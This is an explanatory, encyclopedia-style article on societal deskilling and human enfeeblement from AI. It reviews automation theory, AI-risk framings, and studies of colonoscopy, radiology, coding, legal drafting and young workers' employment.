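# Societal deskilling, enfeeblement and the loss of human competence to AI

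## What it means for a society to lose competence

Societal deskilling is a society-wide loss of the human ability to do skilled work that the society depends on. Machines have been taking over skilled work for more than two centuries, and few people today miss some of the lost skills, such as hand-loom weaving. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed debate about whether such losses matter because it can do work that earlier machines left to people, such as writing, diagnosis, programming and checking other machines. Some researchers expect societies to adapt much as they did before. Others think people could come to depend on systems that nobody can still check, repair or replace.

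### The basic terms

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or profession through lack of practice. Economists also use the word for the replacement of skilled jobs by jobs that need less training. The two often occur together, but either can happen without the other. For example, a factory can replace its cabinetmakers with less-trained workers while the cabinetmakers keep up their craft at home.

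Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. Someone who never learned a skill needs a teacher, whereas someone whose skill has faded can practise. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, mentions a second-year resident (a doctor still in specialist training) who struggled to explain the reasoning behind an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail. The paper also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that passes for a sound one.

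Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as paper, a calculator or an AI, to do part of one's thinking. It need not involve any loss of skill. A surveyor who uses a calculator offloads arithmetic but may still be able to do it herself. Only her unaided performance, or how well she does without the calculator, would show whether she can. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people hold and pass on through practice but cannot fully put into words.

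Fallback capacity consists of the people, equipment and practice needed to keep a system running when its automation fails. Formal authority cannot replace it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes organisations that still have the legal right and physical access to switch a system off, but find it hard to intervene because they have no workable alternative. It proposes testing whether people could, in practice, take back the tasks they have delegated. Enfeeblement is the extreme case, in which humanity depends on machines and no longer knows how to do without them or direct them.

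### Four levels and four abilities

A society's competence includes the skills of its people, professions and organisations. A person's skill depends on memory, perception and physical ability. A profession maintains skills by training newcomers and having members judge one another's work. An organisation, such as a hospital or a utility company, keeps know-how in its teams and routines, including knowing whom to call in an emergency. Organisational forgetting is the decline of that know-how when a firm or agency stops or slows an activity. A society's competence also includes its industrial commons, meaning the suppliers, skilled workers and shared know-how that many firms in a region draw on.

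A loss at one of these levels is not always a loss at the others. If one surgeon lets a technique lapse while a thousand colleagues keep it up, the profession still has the technique. If a company loses its best engineers to a competitor, society still has their skills. A society can also lose a competence without any individual losing it, if the experts stay sharp until they retire and nobody has learned from them. Studies of whether individuals' skills fade therefore cannot, by themselves, establish or rule out a loss to society.

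Competence can also be classified by what people are able to do with a system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge opens a classic paper on automation with an observation from 1975 that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Four abilities account for most of the competence that matters here.

| Ability | What it takes on a power grid | When a loss would show |
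|---|---|---|
| Operate | Matching generation to demand through the day, with software doing most of the work | Within minutes |
| Supervise | Knowing what the grid ought to be doing, well enough to notice that the software or an alarm is wrong | When the software is wrong |
| Repair | Tracing a fault and replacing the failed line, relay or transformer | After the next big storm |
| Rebuild | Designing and making new equipment, and restarting a dead network | Perhaps not for decades |

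Suppose a country built its power grid with its own engineers and factories, then began buying control software from one foreign firm and transformers from another. The designers retire and the factories close. The utility keeps its skilled control-room staff and line crews, and the lights stay on. By any measure of output, the country is as competent as before, or more so if the new software wastes less power. But it can no longer rebuild the grid on its own, and it may not find out until a war or a supplier's bankruptcy cuts off its supplies. If the next generation of control-room staff has only ever watched the software work, the country also loses the ability to supervise the grid, again without any drop in output.

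A country that lacks a skill has not necessarily made a mistake. Many countries have never made their own large power transformers, and importing them has worked well enough. But those imports come from people who have the skill and who might be hired or persuaded to teach it. If software designs the transformers in every country, there may be nobody left who knows how.

### Braverman's factory and Bainbridge's control room

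The modern argument about deskilling began with factory work. Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) examined the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". In Taylor's day, a machinist at a lathe relied on experience to set twelve variables, including the coolant, the speed and the depth of the cut. Taylor set out to collect that knowledge for management. After twenty-six years and between 30,000 and 50,000 recorded tests, he had a slide rule that gave the best combination for each job, and his machinists worked to instructions from then on.

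Braverman called the underlying principle the separation of conception from execution, meaning that managers work out how to do the job and workers carry it out. The purpose was cheaper labour as well as control. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. In this account, the knowledge moves from the shop floor to the planning office, so the machinists lose it but the firm and the society keep it, apart from any tacit knowledge the slide rule did not capture.

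Critics answered that managers can also raise profits by giving workers more autonomy and new skills. Braverman was more careful than his reputation suggests. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he thought it too simple to claim that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial labour, and that he described new kinds of office and service work emerging as the old crafts declined. Smith and Thompson's *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024) describes his book as the text from which the academic study of the labour process grew.

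*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators' knowledge can fade without passing to anyone else. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Both jobs require skills that come from running the plant by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough watching controls the process like an inexperienced one. Taking over also demands more skill than ordinary running did, because something has usually already gone wrong.

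Operators' knowledge of the plant deteriorates in a similar way. People readily recall what they use often, and they gain working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. They don't retain theory taught in the classroom alone. Operators on manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has no time to do this.

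Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. A deeper difficulty is that the owner installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

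Automated plants in the early 1980s relied on former manual operators to monitor them and were "riding on their skills". Bainbridge was also concerned that later operators could not be expected to have these skills, so that deskilling would turn into never-skilling, but had no data on the later operators.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. Companies and regulators commonly respond to the risks of agents by requiring a human overseer. Mitchell and colleagues object that long use of AI weakens the vigilance, critical thinking and domain skill that an overseer needs, and that agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. This is a position paper, and they say the evidence that Bainbridge's irony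 extends to agents is still emerging.

### How enfeeblement became an AI risk

Braverman and Bainbridge wrote about workplaces, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the claim about civilisation as a whole in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He feared that as people gave more of their work to AI, they would gradually lose the know-how to maintain their civilisation and become passengers on a ship run by machines. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) traces the idea to Russell's book.

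Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, included "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. They used the term broadly, for people growing physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI. They were particularly worried that people and institutions with impaired judgement would mismanage the hazardous technologies they had inherited. They wanted societies to track agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory so that any decline would be noticed.

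The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues emphasise know-how instead. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists enfeeblement second among eight hazards, after weaponisation. In their account, AI makes more and more kinds of labour faster and cheaper, and organisations voluntarily cede control to it to keep up. Displaced workers struggle to re-enter industries that have automated. Since knowledge and skill no longer pay, people have little reason to acquire them, and humanity eventually loses the ability to govern itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds a feedback loop in which AI makes society's problems faster and more complex, and the only feasible response may be to rely on AI even more.

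Both works rely on reasoning about incentives and contain no measurements of declining know-how, and Hendrycks and Mazeika call their hazards speculative. The further claim that the condition could be permanent, and so an existential risk, needs its own argument.

Later catalogues of AI risk still include enfeeblement but classify it differently. Slattery and colleagues, in *The AI risk repository* (2024), mention people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under the heading of lost human agency and autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes helplessness spreading across society through countless small decisions to delegate, amplified by competitive pressure on companies. Rousse thinks the emphasis on know-how misses the worst damage, an erosion of people's capacity to care: to be moved by things, commit to them and look after them together. By that standard, a country could keep all its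 engineers and still become enfeebled. This may be a real danger, but it is much harder to test for than a shortage of people who can repair an electrical transformer.

AI researchers have given the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with any threats to cognitive and mental health. A keyword search will miss papers that use other terms, and researchers in medicine and human factors mostly publish elsewhere, so the counts reflect the priorities of one field rather than the state of the evidence.

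### How much work AI does in late 2026

Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. Its use has spread quickly among people still learning a profession. Tsim and colleagues report that 85.5% of surveyed doctors in graduate training said they already used AI tools for clinical decision support, academic writing and research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

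The most detailed figures are for programming. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, AI agents started more than 40% of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which someone can review before they go in) in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. These figures measure different things, and nobody has measured AI's share of new code across the whole industry.

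Heavy use of AI does not in itself show that people have lost skill, and the best evidence from software firms concerns a bottleneck in supervision instead. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but with agents, code review held back part of the gain because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Supervision had become the scarce ability. The reviewers were evidently still finding things to correct. Many of them presumably learned to program before agents existed, so these firms are much like Bainbridge's plants with their former manual operators.

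### From less practice to no recovery

This kind of delegation can lead to enfeeblement in five steps. People who hand a task to AI get less practice at it, and their unaided performance falls. Employers then need fewer people with the skill, and beginners lose the work they would have learned it from, so there are fewer experts. Once too few experts are left to teach, or too few newcomers want to learn, the skill is no longer passed on, and whatever the experts never wrote down is lost. Organisations then have nobody on staff who can take over when the automation fails. If the failure is widespread and lasts long enough, the society cannot recover, because it no longer has the people it would need to rebuild and no longer knows how to train them.

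Any of these links can hold without the next one following. Practice can fall a long way before performance drops below what the job requires. A shrinking profession may still train enough successors, and a utility can pay for drills that bring in no revenue. The last two links also require the AI to fail, or at least to need correcting; if it never did, even total dependence might do little practical harm. If each link had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the probability of the whole chain would be about 3%. The evidence is also thinner for the later links, because researchers can test a doctor without her software but cannot run a trial on a civilisation. The early links matter even if the later ones never follow, since a hospital whose staff cannot get through a week without their software already has a problem.

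## What happens to trained professionals who use AI

An AI tool can weaken a trained person's unaided performance in several ways. The person may get less practice, so that the skill fades over months and has to be relearned. They may also become less vigilant. A doctor who expects software to flag every suspicious spot may look less carefully, even when the software is off. People can also learn to wait for a prompt and search only where one appears. A doctor who has only become less vigilant may recover soon after losing the tool, but one who has lost the skill needs retraining. Both would do worse on the same test, so a fall in unaided performance is not enough to identify the cause.

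### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have studied how skills decline without practice for more than a century, at first by testing themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes an investigator who learned to type over five months of daily practice, stopped, and tried relearning after 25 years and again after 50, when over 80 years old. People in these early studies got worse, but they relearned their skills faster than they had first learned them.

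In 1998, Arthur and colleagues statistically combined the later research in a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 articles. By Tatel's account, they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without use. A loss of that size would move an average performer to roughly the 8th percentile of the newly trained. Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed. The long-term figure is weakly supported because about half of the data points covered a week or less and only 2% covered more than a year.

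*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) updates this work with 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an earlier meta-analysis of workplace training, found the greatest loss on tasks with moderate mental demands and few physical ones, and the smallest on strongly physical tasks. This suggests that skill loss may be a particular problem in office work, where people now use AI most.

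Medical skills vary just as widely in how quickly they fade. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts a year. Most of the studies in that review tested novices or recent graduates. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found, though, that beginners still had about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year.

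Unlike most of these people, professionals who use AI have years of experience and keep doing the job while the software takes over part of it. An endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a camera) still steers the camera all day, but she gets less practice at spotting abnormalities without help. Researchers can't infer much from the decay curves about how fast that ability would fade, so they have to test it directly.

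### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best direct tests come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer later. Detection software analyses the video and marks suspicious tissue as it appears. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials in which such software raised the detection rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

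Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres during the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors had AI on only some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in both periods. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 of these colonoscopies before the introduction (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the central estimate is right, doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand.

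Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so a seasonal effect, a general trend or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. But *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* points out that the patients and procedures in the second period should, if anything, have favoured higher detection.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of detection software. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The seven less experienced doctors improved only while they had the software, and the six experienced ones did not improve. Neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. The researchers had expected the doctors to improve with the software and to keep the improvement after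 it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, of which 1,739 with AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Second unaided measurement | While doctors still had AI on other days | After AI use had ended |
| Change among experienced doctors | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
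| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a find in the later period with the odds in the earlier one, so 1 would mean no change. The Norwegian interval is consistent with a sizeable loss. For experienced doctors, its lower end of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. For less experienced doctors, the interval runs from 0.79 to 1.34, and the lower end would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. The two studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest, because an odds ratio of 0.8, or a fall from about 28% to 24%, would fit inside the intervals for experienced doctors in both countries.

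The Norwegian trial had limited power to detect such a fall. Pedersen and colleagues give its power to detect a five-point rise as 87%, but that figure is for all 13 doctors combined. A standard calculation that ignores differences between doctors gives the trial about a 75% chance of detecting a five-point fall in the experienced group and less than a 50% chance in the less experienced group. Three of the less experienced doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period. This largely explains why the group's raw rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3% while its odds ratio was only 1.03. Individual results varied widely, and among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

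The definition of a find also affects the comparison. A pathologist has to confirm an adenoma, whereas the Norwegian doctors counted polyps they judged by eye to be at least 5 mm. The software helps a great deal with small growths. In one of the randomised trials, it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If doctors who are used to AI miss mostly tiny growths, the Norwegian measure would not detect it, though such growths are also the least likely to become dangerous. Differences between the patients also make the raw percentages harder to compare. About 60% of those in Norway had symptoms, and the trial left out people with a positive stool test from the national screening programme, who tend to have more adenomas.

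The difference in timing could reconcile the two results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. A temporary effect would fit a drop in vigilance better than a lost skill, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less when detection software was on. But they did not measure unaided colonoscopies during the AI period, so they cannot show that a dip occurred and then passed. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which examined colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction and found no decline. However, doctors may have improved enough for other reasons over those three years to hide a loss.

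Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software much. Their detection rate was 26.7% with it, slightly lower than before, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether they were less enthusiastic about using it. If so, losing the software would have had little effect on them. The Polish study is moderate evidence that doctors do worse without AI while they are used to having it, and the Norwegian study is weaker evidence that the effect does not last.

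### Skill that people have but do not use

In July and August 2026, Sánchez searched for studies of physicians and found direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study. Several radiology experiments examine the related problem of how people perform while using an AI that is wrong.

In one study, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than systems in clinical use have, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a working clinic.

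A smaller experiment separates reliance from lost skill more clearly. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers could still find these cancers, but they used that skill less well when the AI failed to prompt them. Working that way for years would also give them less practice at finding cancers unprompted, which could turn reliance into deskilling, but the experiment was too short to test this.

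A trial with software engineers often comes up in discussions of deskilling, but it measured how much they learned from a new task, not whether they had lost a skill they already had.

### The accountants who lost their software

A Finnish case shows what can happen when a workplace gives up its automation, although the software was not AI. For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues interviewed staff at an IT services firm that did accounting for other companies. The firm had a program for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. Finnish rules allow a company to record that loss differently in its accounts and its tax return, but the company then has to track the difference over the years. The program did all this and filled in the tax forms.

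In 2015 the firm's managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, so the accountants had to work out the figures in spreadsheets. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, a step the old program had carried out automatically. One accountant said they had not known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the reports. Lenharo describes the forgotten work as routine, but it was among the more complicated parts of the job.

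The accountants had stopped paying attention because the program was reliable. They no longer followed what it was doing, kept up with changes in tax law or checked reports for which they were legally responsible, and they rarely opened the function that explained its calculations. The firm had also made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge current. A colleague recalled tuning out in the training sessions because the software already took care of the content, and the responsible accountant left soon after the change of system. As in Bainbridge's control room, the automation's reliability helped to hide the loss, because managers saw good results and had no obvious reason to test anyone.

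The evidence comes from interviews, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. Only three of the people in the 2018 paper had used both systems. One of them had lost the skill. Another had started with the program and never learned to do the work by hand, so the same office had both deskilling and never-skilling.

By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. They studied the tax rules, worked backwards from the old program's reports and wrote manuals for one another, and the firm made outside courses compulsory. They had plenty of help from the supplier, the course teachers and other accountants, who still knew how to do the work. The accountants had lost much of their knowledge to another company, which could sell it back, rather than to their own managers, as Braverman's machinists had.

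### From a few workplaces to a profession

None of these studies shows a loss of skill across a whole profession. The Polish and Norwegian studies cover 32 endoscopists between them, and the accountants all worked for one firm. Surveys can't show such a loss either. In a recent American survey, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills, but they may not have lost any. To show a loss across a profession, researchers would have to test a representative sample of its members without AI, repeat the test over several years and separate the effect of AI from other changes in the work.

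Even a loss on that scale could fall well short of losing the skill. If every endoscopist's unaided detection rate dropped by six percentage points, many more patients would go home with an undetected adenoma. But endoscopists could all still perform colonoscopies and teach others to do so, and the profession might recover much of the loss through practice. The profession would be in a much weaker position if its newer members had never learned to find adenomas without help.

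## How beginners become experts when AI does the beginners' work

People become experts by doing work that is slightly too hard for them, finding out what they got wrong and trying again. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical route for Polish endoscopists. Trainees take a course in theory, watch colonoscopies for a month and practise away from patients. They then do at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision before they finish. Office workers learn similarly, when a senior colleague corrects their work on simple tasks such as fixing a small bug or drafting a routine contract. The firm needs those tasks done anyway, so training is partly a by-product.

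AI can now do many of these simple tasks. When it does, beginners lose the practice and firms lose much of their reason to pay for it. But AI can also give beginners explanations at any hour, worked examples and quick comments on a draft, all of which are often scarce. Beginners still have to make the effort to learn. Experiments have found that they can learn either more or less with AI than without it.

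### Better work, less learning

The largest of the well-known trials took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for nearly 1,000 mathematics students in about fifty classrooms. During four 90-minute practice sessions, one group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT that gave answers on request. A second group had a tutor built on the same model, designed with input from teachers to give hints instead. The control group had only the usual materials, such as the textbook.

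Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than in the control group, and 127% higher with the tutor. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which Bastani and colleagues think happened because they had used it as a crutch. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group, with no significant gain, as Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. A teacher could not have judged from the practice scores alone how much either tool helped students learn.

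In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test for the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group averaged 50% while the others averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

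The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to find them. People who supervise AI need the same skill to check the code it writes.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
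|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

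The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This difference is weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own styles. The more capable or curious engineers may have been the ones who asked.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years and were new only to Trio. The group without AI did better at every level of experience. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the gap would have lasted. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss from agents, because people using them don't even have to work out what to ask.

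*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, another 2025 study, drew far more publicity. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. People using ChatGPT showed less coordinated activity between brain regions than people writing without tools, and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. Only 18 people took part in the final session, in which these two groups swapped conditions. Someone who does less of the writing will presumably show less of the brain activity that goes with it, so we can learn little from the recordings about lasting harm.

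### Gains that outlast the tool

Other learners have kept some of what they gained with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without it immediately afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

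These students mostly used AI as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with it, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later. Like the engineers, the students chose how to use the tool, so the comparison between styles is only suggestive.

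Incentives may partly explain why AI helped these students and harmed the engineers. The students' pay depended on how well they did, whereas the engineers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. The material may matter too. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but people learn to debug largely by doing it. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

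The best-known workplace evidence comes from 5,172 customer-support agents who were given AI suggestions during live chats. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a 30% gain for the least skilled and least experienced agents. When the AI system went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they first got it. They seem to have learned some of the better agents' habits from the suggestions. The evidence covers one kind of work at one firm, and the outages were not a planned experiment.

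Orzeszko and colleagues found something similar in colonoscopy. They compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it, looking at the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did alone and without AI. The AI-trained doctors found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also spent longer inspecting the bowel, a median of nine minutes instead of eight, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully. (Inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.)

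The result is less certain than six thousand patients would suggest, because only six doctors took part. Detection rates vary so much between doctors that the AI-trained group may simply have included better ones. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors improved with the software and lost the improvement without it. Still, it is plausible that detection software suits trainees better than it suits experts. A trainee who uses it still steers the camera and searches the bowel, and gets an immediate correction when she overlooks something. An engineer who has AI write the code doesn't practise writing it, so she has no attempt of her own to correct.

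The longest randomised trial on this question lasted three months. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and gave some of them an AI drafting assistant. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. They rated drafts written with AI 0.34 standard deviations higher than those written without it after ten days, and 0.38 higher after ninety.

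At the end, all the lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. Senior lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than colleagues who had not, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 67th percentile. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, even though AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones. The senior lawyers may have learned more because they already knew enough to judge a suggestion and see why it was good. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Autor has warned young professionals about an "illusion of competence".

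The result for juniors is shaky, though. A Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), notes that only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and only seven of them had worked without AI. With so small a comparison group, the trial could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google paid for it, supplied the tool and employs most of the researchers.

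### Fewer places to practise

Beginners can also lose practice when an expert no longer needs their help. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, described this in surgery in *Shadow Learning* (2019). In a conventional operation, the surgeon needs an assistant, and a trainee can fill that role and do more as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments from a console. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that trainees' participation therefore became less necessary and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

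Some of Beane's trainees became competent anyway by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than their programmes intended, spent hours on simulators and recorded operations, and found chances to operate with little supervision. Most trainees did not manage this, even though the robot had not replaced any surgeon's skill and the hospitals were still officially training surgeons. A senior programmer with a team of AI agents may have as little need for a junior as the surgeon at the console has for a trainee.

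If so, firms should be hiring fewer juniors, and American payroll data suggest that they are. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, compared occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms seem mostly to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

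Whether AI caused this is disputed. Several facts point towards AI:

- The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to assist workers, employment is flat or rising.
- It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs, or allow for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates.
- It kept widening well after interest rates had peaked.

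But the gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account, and some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for firms' overall hiring depend heavily on how the researchers set them up. They call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet settle the cause. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the data do not show how much.

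The pattern is worrying for training, whatever its cause. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The experienced workers gained that tacit knowledge on the job, often in posts like those that firms are now leaving unfilled. An 11% fall would shrink the next generation of experts without eliminating it, but another decade of decline at this pace would be much more serious.

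### Whether schools and employers can keep the route open

Exams taken without AI are the simplest reform. They would have exposed the problem in the Turkish classrooms, and they give students a reason to learn even when AI can do their homework. Yao cites an MIT committee that suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where they can't use it on the main assessment.

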